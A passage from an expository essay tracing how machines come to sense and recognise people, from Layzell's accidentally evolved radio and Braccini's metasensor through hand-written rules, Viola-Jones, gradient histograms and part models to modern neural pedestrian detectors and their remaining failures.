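His limit matters much more for poorer sensors. The Khepera, a small research robot that Bird and colleagues use as an example, has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors. A great many different objects produce the same sixteen readings.

### Thompson's circuit

In the 1990s researchers began to evolve real circuits, using genetic algorithms like those Harvey and colleagues had used to evolve simulated robots. The computer still generated the designs, but it tested each one by configuring actual electronics and measuring the output. Adrian Thompson wanted to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. He used a small corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a computer can reset.

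Thompson's circuit had neither a clock to count against nor a capacitor charging through a resistor at a known rate, one of which an engineer would normally provide. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that it contained several loops in which signals ran unsynchronised. Its timing depended on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly parasitic capacitance, the slight and unintended storage of charge in wires and components. This property changed the circuit's internal delays with the input frequency. Conventional design rules would have forbidden both the loops and the timing method, yet the circuit used less of the chip than a conventional one.

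Selection therefore produced a recogniser whose mechanism nobody had written and nobody could fully explain. The two tones reached it as electrical signals on an input that Thompson provided, so selection did not produce a sensor.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell came closer to an evolved sensor while trying to make something else. He built a circuit board, the "evolvable motherboard", with a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. A computer could set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second. If each switch is either on or off, the board has 2<sup>1,500</sup> possible settings, or about 10<sup>450</sup>.

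Layzell plugged in ten transistors and tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, with a target of 25 kHz. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor. Large capacitors are hard to build into chips and cost money to add outside them, so he wanted to do without. In his first attempts he rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, but a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so selection had nothing to work on. He therefore decided to reward any strong output, even noise. The score was

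*a* + *k* · (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) · (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|) if *f* was above 60 Hz, and otherwise just *a*.

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant set by the measuring equipment. The fraction is the lowest frequency in 20 samples divided by the highest, so it is larger for steadier signals. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. A perfectly steady 25 kHz signal gives the second term its maximum value. A signal that averages 20 kHz, and whose lowest frequency is 90% of its highest, gives 0.9 × 20/25, or 72% of that maximum.

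The 60 Hz limit was meant to exclude hum from the mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz in Britain. So Layzell had foreseen and blocked one way a signal from the surroundings could be mistaken for an oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency, with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved in real hardware to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well but were not oscillators. Viewed on an oscilloscope, their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, at a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

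A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high resistance at its input, or the faint signal is lost. The board's printed metal tracks served as the aerial, and they led to a switch in its open position, which has a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near, and it fell again if the person was earthed. This is good evidence for the high resistance. The evidence that the signals came from the computers is weaker, because Bird and Layzell do not report switching the computers off to check, and at least one had to stay on to run the experiment.

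The radio shows that selection can produce a sensor nobody asked for from parts meant for other purposes. Layzell supplied the switches to connect transistors and the tracks to carry current between them. Bird and Layzell compare this reuse with the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which were once part of the jaw. They had a later article corrected because its editors had changed the text to say that the researchers, rather than the circuits, had made the aerial.

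The radio was also a failure, because Layzell wanted an oscillator. His formula used the strength and steadiness of the output as a proxy for oscillation, but a borrowed signal could also be strong and steady. The 20 samples were 100 microseconds apart and covered only 2 milliseconds, and a passing radio signal could look steady enough over that time. Sampling for longer might have excluded the radios, just as the 60 Hz limit excluded mains hum, but somebody would first have had to think of radio. Layzell discovered the problem only because he examined the circuits in a way that was not part of the scoring.

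### Dependence on the laboratory

Other circuits from the same research were real oscillators, but they worked only under conditions that nobody had noticed. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and filters on the mains, so the circuits must have been reacting to tiny disturbances in the voltage. After the computer configured such a circuit again, the circuit worked whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer had set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that this order left behind a state that the circuit needed, such as a stored charge.

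In earlier experiments, circuits had come to rely on the oscilloscope Layzell used to observe them. Current leaked to earth through the instrument, and when he unplugged it, the circuit failed. When the researchers replaced the transistors in one typical oscillator with others of the same type, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

A manufacturer could hardly sell such a circuit, because each copy would contain slightly different transistors and every customer would have different appliances. Bird and Layzell point out that organisms in very stable habitats are similarly specialised, and that general solutions appear only where conditions vary. One possible remedy is to test every candidate on several boards, in different rooms, with the soldering iron on and off. However, the experimenter would have to decide what to vary, and a circuit might still depend on something that stayed the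 same. Constraining the circuits, for instance by giving them a clock, would also make them more predictable, but Bird and Layzell warn that it would remove the freedom that produced the radio.

### Whether a simulation could produce a new sensor

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new sensor. They count a sensor as new only if the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which disturbances serve as stimuli. In a simulation, the programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant in the surroundings to keep the amount of computing manageable. A simulation of Layzell's experiment would have included transistors and switches, but probably not the radio noise from the other computers in the room, and no simulated circuit could then have picked it up. Their own attempt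 at simulation supports this view, because the simulated circuits did not oscillate even when the model included all the parasitic capacitance they expected the real circuit to have.

One reply is that people can set the rules of a system without foreseeing everything that follows from them. The rules of chess were settled long ago, but nobody has thought of most of the possible positions. Similarly, a simulation that calculated electric fields and charges in enough detail would not need a list of sensors. A metal track would act as an aerial because that follows from the equations, even if the programmer had thought of it only as a wire.

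This reply seems right in principle, but it does not remove the practical difficulty. The researchers simulated the circuit that relied on the oscilloscope by adding a resistance to represent the instrument, and the simulated circuit worked. But they knew what to add because they had already seen the real circuit fail without the oscilloscope. To produce the radio unprompted, a simulation would need to include the fields from every machine in the room, in so much detail that each test would be very slow. Real laboratories have limits too, since no circuit can evolve to detect a signal that never enters the room, but nobody has to program what is already there. Bird and colleagues themselves call it "undecided and controversial" whether pure computation can generate new basic elements.

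### The metasensor, and why the approach stayed rare

Michele Braccini, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, finds that little has been done in this direction since Pask and Thompson. Most research called sensor evolution starts with ready-made sensors and uses an algorithm to choose their number, positions and ranges. In 1996, for example, Balakrishnan and Honavar evolved the positions and ranges of a robot's sensors together with its control program. The evolved robots used fewer sensors than were available, even though extra sensors did not lower their score. This saves hardware, but the designer still decides what the robot can detect.

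Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, proposed adding a layer between the world and a robot's existing sensors. This "metasensor" would have sensors of its own, learn to interpret their signals, and pass the result to the robot in a form the robot could already sense. If the robot had only light sensors, the metasensor would have to shine lights at them. The robot's owner could then give it a new task without changing its control program, which is useful when that program is inaccessible or too expensive to alter.

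In a longer article under the same title, Braccini (2025) tested the idea in a simulation. The robot steered away from light, and the metasensor had to make it avoid three red areas that covered about a third of the floor. It had four sensors that detected red, and a small neural network turned their signals into extra light on the robot's left or right. A genetic algorithm adjusted the network over 100 generations of 100 candidates, and Braccini repeated the process 30 times. In tests of 1,000 steps, the median for the best candidates was 53.5 steps on red, compared with about 333 for a robot that spread its time evenly over the floor. A simple set of rules that Braccini wrote by hand averaged 77.9. (The article defines one term of the score so that it would reward time spent on red, presumably a misprint, as the robots learned to avoid it.)

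The experiment shows that a robot's behaviour can change substantially without any change to its control program. It does not show a machine making a sensor, because Braccini chose four detectors of red for a task about red. In Cariani's classification this is adaptive computation on fixed sensors. Braccini suggests using sensors with a much wider range, such as one that covers radio frequencies from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz, so that evolution would have more signals to interpret. Like the camera, such a sensor would allow many possible distinctions without adding a new kind of signal. In 2024 he left for future work the question of whether a version in physical hardware could go further.

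Braccini says such research is scarce mainly because the physical parts of a robot's sensors cannot easily change. The threads in Pask's dish could grow and dissolve, but a finished microphone or camera cannot turn into something else. Braccini mentions one robot that reshapes the tip of its arm by squeezing out melted plastic adhesive, but considers the process expensive and too closely tied to one material and one purpose. Testing is another obstacle. Layzell's board could try a new circuit in a few thousandths of a second, whereas a physical robot takes far longer over each trial and, as Bird and colleagues note, usually needs constant supervision.

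The results were also hard to use. Pask left no procedure that others are known to have repeated, and Layzell's oscillators depended on the particular transistors in them. Engineers cannot easily predict when a circuit will fail if they don't understand how it works.

Demand was probably low as well. A new sense is most useful when nobody knows which physical signal carries the information, which is rarely the problem in recognising people. A person can find a child in most photographs of a bedroom, so light carries enough information for the task, and engineers could buy cameras to record it.

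## Hand-written recognisers of people, 1966 to 2012

Once a robot has a camera, its makers still have to write the recogniser. Suppose that a programmer is working on a small delivery robot that drives along pavements and crosses roads. She starts by defining a person in terms that a camera can check. Her program divides each picture into regions and reports a person when a region passes five rules:

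1. It is upright, meaning taller than it is wide.
2. It has two legs.
3. It is between 1.2 and 2.1 metres tall.
4. Part of it is the colour of skin.
5. It moves against the background.

These rules find most adults who walk past in clear view. They do worse on some other things the robot might meet in an ordinary street:

| | Upright | Two legs | Height | Skin | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
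| Wheelchair user | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Crawling toddler | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Someone bending behind a bicycle | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Mannequin in a shop doorway | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Poster of a walker on a passing bus | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The program misses all three people and raises a false alarm over the poster. It correctly ignores the mannequin, but it also ignores anyone standing still at a bus stop, for the same reason.

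The programmer can fix each of these errors, but each fix makes the program mistake other objects for people. If she drops the movement rule, the program finds the people at the bus stop but also reports the mannequin. If she accepts two wheels in place of two legs, it finds the wheelchair user but also a luggage trolley piled with tan suitcases. To include the toddler, she has to drop the rules about legs, posture and height. That leaves only colour and movement, and a cardboard box blowing along the road satisfies both rules. The skin rule also fails for someone in gloves and a scarf, and if she sets the range of colours from photographs of light-skinned people, the program will miss dark-skinned people more often.

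She might instead give points for each rule a region passes and accept any region whose total reaches a threshold. This helps the wheelchair user, who passes four of the five rules. But the poster passes all five, so no person can outscore it, whatever non-negative points she gives each rule. A second camera would let her measure depth and reject the poster for being flat. But the mannequin is as solid as a person, and it passes every rule that the person behind the bicycle passes, plus three more, so no threshold would let her accept that person and reject the mannequin.

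### Family resemblance and graded categories

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar difficulty with words in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what all games have in common, considering board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball against a wall. These differ in whether anyone wins and in whether they need skill or luck. He found no feature they all share, only overlapping similarities, which he compared to the similarities in build, eyes and gait among family members.

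In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate how good an example of an everyday category each item was. They agreed that a robin was a very good example of a bird and a penguin a poor one. With Carolyn Mervis, she also asked people to list the attributes of things such as vehicles and pieces of furniture. Very few attributes belonged to every member of a category, and the members people rated as most typical were those that shared the most attributes with the others.

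These findings don't prove that such categories lack definitions. *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) reports graded ratings for odd numbers too. Students rated 3 a better odd number than 447, although they knew the exact definition of "odd".

The category "person" may have a sharp boundary, like "odd number", rather than a loose one, like "game". A crawling toddler is clearly a person, and a mannequin, once inspected, clearly is not. The family resemblance is among camera images of people. A walker seen from the front and a wheelchair user both show a head and shoulders, and the wheelchair user and the toddler both show skin and movement, but there may be no measurable feature that all images of people have and all other images lack. Wittgenstein's observation therefore helps to explain why a recogniser is hard to write even for a category that is easy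 to define.

A designer can avoid the difficulty by relying on a single proxy cue. In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria recognise people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent, and attack visitors who don't. This rule is easy to write and check, and the robots apply it correctly.

### From bricks to cylinders

Early work on computer vision dealt with much simpler objects than people. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned for students and staff at MIT to build "a significant part of a visual system" over one summer. His list of objects was modest, though people often retell the project as a plan to solve vision in a few months. In July the programs were to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August they were to move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette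 packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

The programs would first divide a picture into regions of constant colour or texture, then trace each region's boundary and describe its shape. To recognise an object, they would compare these descriptions with hand-written patterns. The pattern for a cylinder, for instance, had one face with a smooth convex boundary and another bounded by a straight line, a convex curve, a second straight line parallel to the first, and a concave curve. Each pattern came with an action, which might add to the description or call another part of the program. Papert wanted further rules to be easy to add.

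This method suits bricks and cylinders, which are rigid and whose geometry determines their outline from every angle. It suits people less well because they bend and wear clothes. In 1978 David Marr and Keith Nishihara, also at MIT, proposed a way of describing shapes that bend, in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three-Dimensional Shapes*. At the coarsest level, the description represents a person as a single upright cylinder. It then divides this into cylinders for the torso, head, arms and legs, divides an arm into an upper arm and a forearm, and so on down to the fingers. The description records the relative lengths of the cylinders and the angles at which they join, measured from the body itself, so it stays the same when the camera moves. A vision system would search a catalogue of such models for the one that best matched an image.

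This was mainly a theory of how vision might work. The hardest step was finding the cylinders in an actual picture, where a long coat can merge two legs into one shape and a table can hide them both.

David Hogg used a cylinder model in *Model-Based Vision: A Program to See a Walking Person* (1983). His program looked for the walker in the part of the picture that had changed. It then tried out postures, calculated where the edges of the cylinders would appear in the picture for each one, and kept the posture whose edges matched best. Hand-written limits on how a walker's joints can move kept the search manageable from one frame to the next. The program could follow one person walking across a fixed scene, but it assumed that the moving thing was a person, whereas the delivery robot has to decide whether a person is there at all.

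### Weights from data

Later researchers mostly gave up describing the body and scanned the picture with a window. A sliding-window detector takes a rectangle of fixed shape, places it at thousands of positions and sizes, and decides each time whether it contains a person. The programmer does not have to write that decision as a rule. If each window yields a list of measurements *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ, the detector can calculate

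*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

and report a person when the total is high enough. This resembles the delivery robot's points system, except that there are far more measurements, weights may be negative, and a program sets them from examples. Negative weights matter because they let a feature count against a person.

Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection* (2012), credit one of the first detectors of this type to Constantine Papageorgiou and Tomaso Poggio. It measured differences in brightness between neighbouring areas at several scales. The designers still chose what to measure, but a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two groups of examples, learned how much each measurement should count.

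### Letting the data choose the features

In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) left the choice of measurements to a training program as well. Their detector looked for faces in windows of 24 by 24 pixels. Each measurement, or feature, was the difference in total brightness between two, three or four adjoining rectangles. A window has over 180,000 possible features, too many to calculate every time, so the program had to choose a few thousand.

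It used AdaBoost. Every training example starts with a weight. The program finds the single feature and threshold that separate faces from other windows with the lowest weighted error, *e*. It then multiplies the weight of each example that this feature classified correctly by *e*/(1 − *e*), so that the misclassified examples count for more when the program chooses the next feature. Each feature's vote in the final decision is log((1 − *e*)/*e*). With an error of 0.2, the weights of the correctly classified examples fall to a quarter and the feature's vote is log 4. A feature with an error of 0.45, not much better than a coin toss, has a vote about one seventh as large.

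The first feature the program selected compared the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually brighter. The second compared the eyes with the bridge of the nose. A person might have thought of both, but probably not of the thousands that followed. Many of those had error rates between 0.4 and 0.5 when the program chose them.

With 200 features, the detector found 95% of faces and raised a false alarm on one window in 14,084. The 130 pictures in the main test contained about 75 million windows, so the same rate would give about 5,300 false alarms, or 41 per picture.

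More features would reduce the false alarms but slow the detector down. Viola and Jones therefore arranged their features in a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage used one feature and the next used ten. The detector rejected a window as soon as it failed a stage. Nearly all windows failed early, so the detector calculated an average of only 10 of its 6,061 features per window. It could process 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary computer of the time. Each stage had to keep almost every face, because if each lost 1% of the faces that reached it, the whole cascade would lose about 32%.

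In the main test of 507 faces, the finished detector found 76.1% of them with 10 false alarms and 93.9% with 167. People still chose the trade-off between finding more faces and raising fewer false alarms, as well as the shapes of the rectangles. They had also marked the 4,916 training faces and checked that another 9,544 pictures contained no faces.

The faces were upright and looked towards the camera. A face varies much less than a whole body, because the eyes, nose and cheeks keep nearly the same arrangement. When Dollár and colleagues tested a version trained on whole people, it did far worse than later detectors.

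### Gradient histograms

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, at the French research institute INRIA, designed the measurements by hand, left only the weights to training, and got much better results in recognising whole people. Their measurements, called histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), record the directions of the edges in each small part of the window and discard most other information, such as the colour of a coat.

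*Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, sets out the calculation. For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the pixel on its left from that of the pixel on its right to get *g*ₓ, and does the same vertically to get *g*<sub>y</sub>. The strength and direction of the edge are then

*g* = √(*g*ₓ² + *g*<sub>y</sub>²) and *θ* = tan⁻¹(*g*<sub>y</sub>/*g*ₓ).

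If *g*<sub>x</sub> is 40 and *g*<sub>y</sub> is 30, the strength is 50 and the direction about 37°. Reversing both signs gives the same direction, so a dark coat against a pale wall produces the same result as a pale coat against a dark wall.

The window is 64 pixels wide and 128 high, and the program divides it into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, making 8 columns and 16 rows. In each cell it sorts the pixels into 9 ranges of direction and adds up their strengths. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2, moving one cell at a time, which gives 7 positions across and 15 down. Within each block it rescales the numbers to reduce the effect of shadows and bright light. One window therefore produces

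7 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 9 directions = 3,780 numbers.

Without the overlap there would be only 8 × 16 × 9 = 1,152 numbers. Most cells belong to four blocks, so the program measures their edges against four different surroundings. A support vector machine then learns one weight for each of the 3,780 numbers. Together the weights are roughly a template of where a standing person's edges should be, with strong weights around the head, shoulders and legs.

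On a set of photographs collected by Dalal and Triggs, the whole-body version of the Viola-Jones detector had an average miss rate of 72%, compared with 46% for their gradient histograms. Dollár and colleagues tested the histograms with Dalal and Triggs's own code, but two members of Dollár's team had reconstructed the Viola-Jones version, so part of the gap may come from how well each was built. Still, nearly every detector in the team's later comparison used gradient histograms in some form, and the team knew of no single feature that had outperformed them. Handing more decisions to the training program therefore did not always help, at least with the data and methods of the time. Dollár's own detector combined the two approaches. People specified colours and edge directions as its inputs, and boosting chose which rectangles to measure in them.

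### Letting the data find the parts

A single template suits people who stand upright but not people who bend or stretch. One remedy was to detect the head, arms and legs separately, then check that they were plausibly arranged. In 2001, researchers at MIT trained such detectors from examples, so the researchers had to choose the body parts and supply examples of each.

Pedro Felzenszwalb, David McAllester and Deva Ramanan removed much of that work in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model* (2008). Their detector has a coarse template for the whole object and finer templates for several parts. Every part has a usual position, and a part that lies elsewhere incurs a penalty that grows with the distance. For each placement of the whole template, the total is

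*R* + Σᵢ max(*m*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ),

where *R* is how well the whole template matches, *m*ᵢ is how well part *i* matches at some position, and *d*ᵢ is the penalty for that position. The detector tries the possible positions for each part and keeps the best. If someone leans forward, the part that usually matches the head can follow it, at a small cost.

The training pictures had a box around each object but no information about its parts. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2009) describes how the program estimated where the parts were. It used its current templates to find the best position for every part in each picture of a person. It then treated those positions as correct, adjusted the weights, and repeated both steps with the improved templates. It also searched the other pictures for windows that it wrongly classified as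 people and trained on those.

The designers did not define a head for the program, and its parts did not have to match anatomical ones. They still chose the number of parts and had the program work from gradient histograms. The 2008 version scored twice as high at finding people as the best entry in a 2006 public competition, and it beat the best 2007 results in 10 of 20 categories, which included cars and cows. The same program could learn all of these categories because almost nothing in it was specific to people, whereas Hogg's cylinders would not have worked for finding a car.

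### The 2012 evaluation

By then there were many detectors, and their makers had tested them on different pictures in different ways. Dollár and colleagues compared 16 of them under the same conditions. They filmed about 10 hours of video from a car driving around Los Angeles, then spent about 400 hours marking 350,000 boxes around about 2,300 pedestrians. The annotators labelled about 110 of these "Person?" because they were not sure they were people, and these were not counted in the scoring.

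A pedestrian's height in the picture shows how much time a driver has to react. With the camera used, a person 1.8 metres tall and *h* pixels high in the picture was about 1,800/*h* metres away. At 55 km/h, the car would reach someone 80 pixels high in 1.5 seconds and someone 30 pixels high in 4 seconds. About 69% of the boxes marking pedestrians were between these two heights, the range in which a warning system most needed to find people.

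The evaluation scored each detector by its average miss rate at nine settings, from one false alarm per 100 pictures to one per picture. The last column below gives the best result among the 16 detectors for each row, which did not always come from the same detector.

| Pedestrians | Viola-Jones | Gradient histograms | Part model (2009) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 pixels or taller, fully visible | 90% | 44% | 34% | 22% |
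| 30 to 80 pixels, fully visible | 99% | 87% | 86% | 77% |
| Under 30 pixels | 100% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| 50 pixels or taller, fully visible | 94% | 66% | 61% | 48% |
| 50 pixels or taller, up to 35% hidden | 99% | 84% | 81% | 73% |
| 35 to 80% hidden | 99% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

Seventy percent of the pedestrians had something in front of them in at least one frame. As more of a pedestrian was hidden, a detector with parts got worse about as fast as the others, although in principle it could still find the head when a parked car hid the legs. The hidden areas were quite predictable, because most obstacles stand on the ground and cover the feet first, but few of the detectors used this.

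People could identify pedestrians between 30 and 80 pixels high fairly well in the same pictures, so the pictures held enough detail at that size and the errors came from the recognisers. Below 30 pixels, the annotators had trouble too. The most accurate detector was also slow, taking about four minutes per picture when it looked for people 50 pixels high. A car at 55 km/h travels nearly 4 kilometres in that time.

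The results depended heavily on the choice of pictures. On Dalal and Triggs's set, mostly holiday photographs with large, clear figures, the best detectors missed only 20 to 22% of people. On the street video they missed 51% or more, even when the test left out small and heavily hidden pedestrians. Two of the detectors had also learned to rely on an irrelevant cue. Their makers had cut out the training pictures of people and of backgrounds in different ways, which left traces near the edges that the detectors used to tell the two apart. These detectors did very well on other cut-out windows, and researchers discovered the mistake only when they ran them on whole pictures. As with the circuits that picked up radio signals, the makers had not thought to exclude this way of scoring well.

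These figures are for detectors that saw one picture at a time, most of them trained on the holiday photographs. Dollár and colleagues expected that more suitable training data, tracking and additional sensors would reduce the errors. The figures also cannot settle whether hand specification fails. None of the 16 detectors was entirely hand-written, and all of them missed most of the small pedestrians, so comparing them does not show how many of the errors came from the hand-designed parts. Better evidence on this question came after 2012 from neural-network detectors, which learn their features too.

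### Where hand-written recognisers worked

During the same decades, hand-written recognisers became routine in shops and factories. American supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974. The usual code there has 12 digits, each printed as two bars and two spaces of specified widths, and the last digit is a check on the others. A scanner adds the digits in odd positions, multiplies the total by 3 and adds the digits in even positions. If the result is not a multiple of 10, the scanner rejects the reading. For the code 036000291452, this gives

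3 × (0 + 6 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 5) + (3 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 4 + 2) = 42 + 18 = 60.

Misreading one digit changes the total by a number from 1 to 9, or by 3 times that number, and neither can be a multiple of 10. The check therefore catches every error in a single digit, and its designers could prove this without testing it.

They could do this because they had also designed the thing to be recognised. In factory inspection, engineers usually have to accept the object as it is, but they can control nearly everything around it. In the 1970s, General Motors developed CONSIGHT to locate metal parts on a conveyor belt. Dirty castings are hard to distinguish from a dirty belt by brightness, so the engineers shone a narrow line of light across the belt at an angle. Where a part passed under the light, its height shifted the line sideways, and the system only had to detect gaps in a straight line. The program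 did not need a general description of a casting, because nothing else was supposed to be on the belt.

Both tasks are closed, and people did a good deal of work to make them so. Errors also do little harm. If a scanner can't read a crumpled label, the cashier types in the number, and an inspection system can send anything doubtful to a person. But the delivery robot's programmer did not choose what pedestrians look like or where they walk, and a pedestrian the robot fails to detect may be hurt before anyone can correct the mistake.

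Engineers can make the task of recognising people easier to specify by having them wear something designed for a machine to find, such as a vest with a printed pattern. This is practical in a warehouse that controls who comes in, but on a public street, a robot that looked only for the vest would miss almost everyone.

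## Learned recognisers of people since 2012

Today the delivery robot's programmer would probably collect pictures and train a neural network, a program that passes a picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, usually replaces negative totals with zero, and sends the results to the next layer. The programmer chooses the number of layers and how they connect, and training sets the weights, of which there are often tens of millions.

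### How training sets the weights

Annotators first draw a box around every person in the training pictures. The network then proposes its own boxes, each with a probability *p* that it contains a person, and the training program measures the error. For a box that does contain a person, a common measure is −ln *p*, which is 1.61 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. A second term, added to the error, grows as the network's box differs more from the annotator's.

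The program then works out how fast the total error *E* would change if each weight *w* rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*.

The designers choose the step size *η*. If the error falls by 0.2 for each unit that a weight rises, and *η* is 0.01, the program raises that weight by 0.002. It adjusts all the weights in this way at once, then moves on to the next pictures, and repeats this many thousands of times.

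Many vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so a pattern learned in one place can be recognised anywhere else. After training, the grids in the first layer mostly respond to edges at various angles and to patches of colour, so the network learns something like gradient histograms. Later layers combine these responses into features that nobody wrote and that researchers can only partly describe. Such a network is a learned recogniser, meaning that its inner workings come from training on examples.

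### The 2012 result and the argument over built-in knowledge

The turning point for this method was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network with about 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. All five of the Toronto network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team, which used hand-designed features.

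Pedestrian detection changed more slowly. On the Caltech benchmark, a set of Los Angeles street video collected by Dollár and colleagues, the best detectors of 2012 missed 51% of reasonably large and visible pedestrians. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) lists several detectors with miss rates of roughly 35 to 46%. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues report in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) that the best detector had reached 18.5% by 2015, though it still fed gradient histograms and colours to boosted decision trees. So hand-designed features caused less of the earlier failure than the 2012 figures might suggest. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reported a miss rate of 6.45% with a neural network.

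In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued from results like these that building in human knowledge helps at first but eventually holds a system back, while search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He wrote that vision researchers had discarded the edges and cylinders of earlier programs, and that modern networks kept only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

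Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose each network's architecture, assemble its training set and write the labels. He called the claim that learning removes human knowledge "sleight of hand", because learning only moves the work elsewhere. He also thought that networks still lacked some knowledge that people have. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour in different lights.

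Sutton and Brooks were partly answering different questions. Sutton was predicting which methods win as computing power grows, and Brooks was counting everything that people still contribute. They nearly agree on the mechanism, since neither thinks anyone should go back to writing rules for recognising legs and skin.

A recent detector illustrates how much people still decide. Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du (2026), in *Strip-Fusion*, combined an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Their error measure had five terms:

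*E* = *R*<sub>v</sub> + *R*<sub>t</sub> + *O*<sub>v</sub> + *O*<sub>t</sub> + *βD*.

The *R* terms measure how badly the boxes fit in the visible and thermal pictures, and the *O* terms measure the network's errors in predicting whether anything is there. *D* pushes the features from the less reliable camera towards those from the more reliable one, and the designers set its importance, *β*. They also wrote a final rule by hand, which keeps a detection only if the visible and thermal branches place overlapping boxes. This removes false alarms but could also discard a person whom one branch fails to find. Each branch receives features from both cameras, so the rule is less strict than requiring each camera to detect the person on its own.

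### How many people detectors still miss

Zhang and colleagues measured how well people do at the same task. Annotators looked for pedestrians in single frames from the Caltech video, shown in random order so that they could not use movement. When set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the annotators. Detectors have improved a good deal since then, and the comparison covers only daytime streets in one city.

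Zhang and colleagues also sorted one leading detector's errors by hand. Many of its false alarms were vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights, so a trained detector could mistake upright objects for people, much as a hand-written rule did. It often missed people who were small or partly hidden. The small ones were often blurred too, but the detector missed them because they covered too few pixels, not because of blur or poor contrast.

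Partly hidden pedestrians are still hard to detect. In 2012 the best detector on the Caltech video missed 93% of people who were 35 to 80% hidden. *VLPD* (2023) reports a miss rate of 37.7% for heavily hidden people. On KITTI, a set of German street pictures, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) found that a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones.

What hides a person also matters. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separately counts people hidden by objects, by other pedestrians or by both. In a crowd, another person's arm or shoulder is also evidence of a person, so the difficulty is telling individuals apart. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows a standard detector responding to neighbouring people as a single blob. This could be acceptable in a robot that only has to stop for people, but not in one that has to predict where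 each of them will walk.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined which parts of the body eight detectors rely on. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and hiding the lower body, as a parked car can, raised it most. The detectors also missed more people seen from the side, and missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. Training had produced a weaker version of the rule that a person has two visible legs, although nobody had written that rule. People waiting at a crossing often stand with their legs together, so a missed pedestrian may be about to step into the road.

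Results for distant pedestrians have improved less than the headline figures. *Too Far to See?* (2017) reduced the miss rate for them on the Caltech video from about 60% to 41.85%. *VLPD* still had a miss rate of 52.4% for all pedestrians on that video. This was higher than its rate for heavily hidden pedestrians alone, because the full set includes people only a few dozen pixels tall.

Adding an infrared camera helps detect people at night. *M2I2HA* (2026) used 15,488 pairs of visible and infrared pictures, most taken in near darkness, and detection was clearly worse with visible light alone than with both. With both, the detector scored 95.5% on average precision, a measure that combines finding people with avoiding false alarms. That score accepts a box if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. When the required overlap was raised to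 three quarters, the score fell to 68.0%. The detector usually found the person but often placed the box imprecisely, which matters if a robot uses the box to estimate distance.

### Recognisers prompted by words

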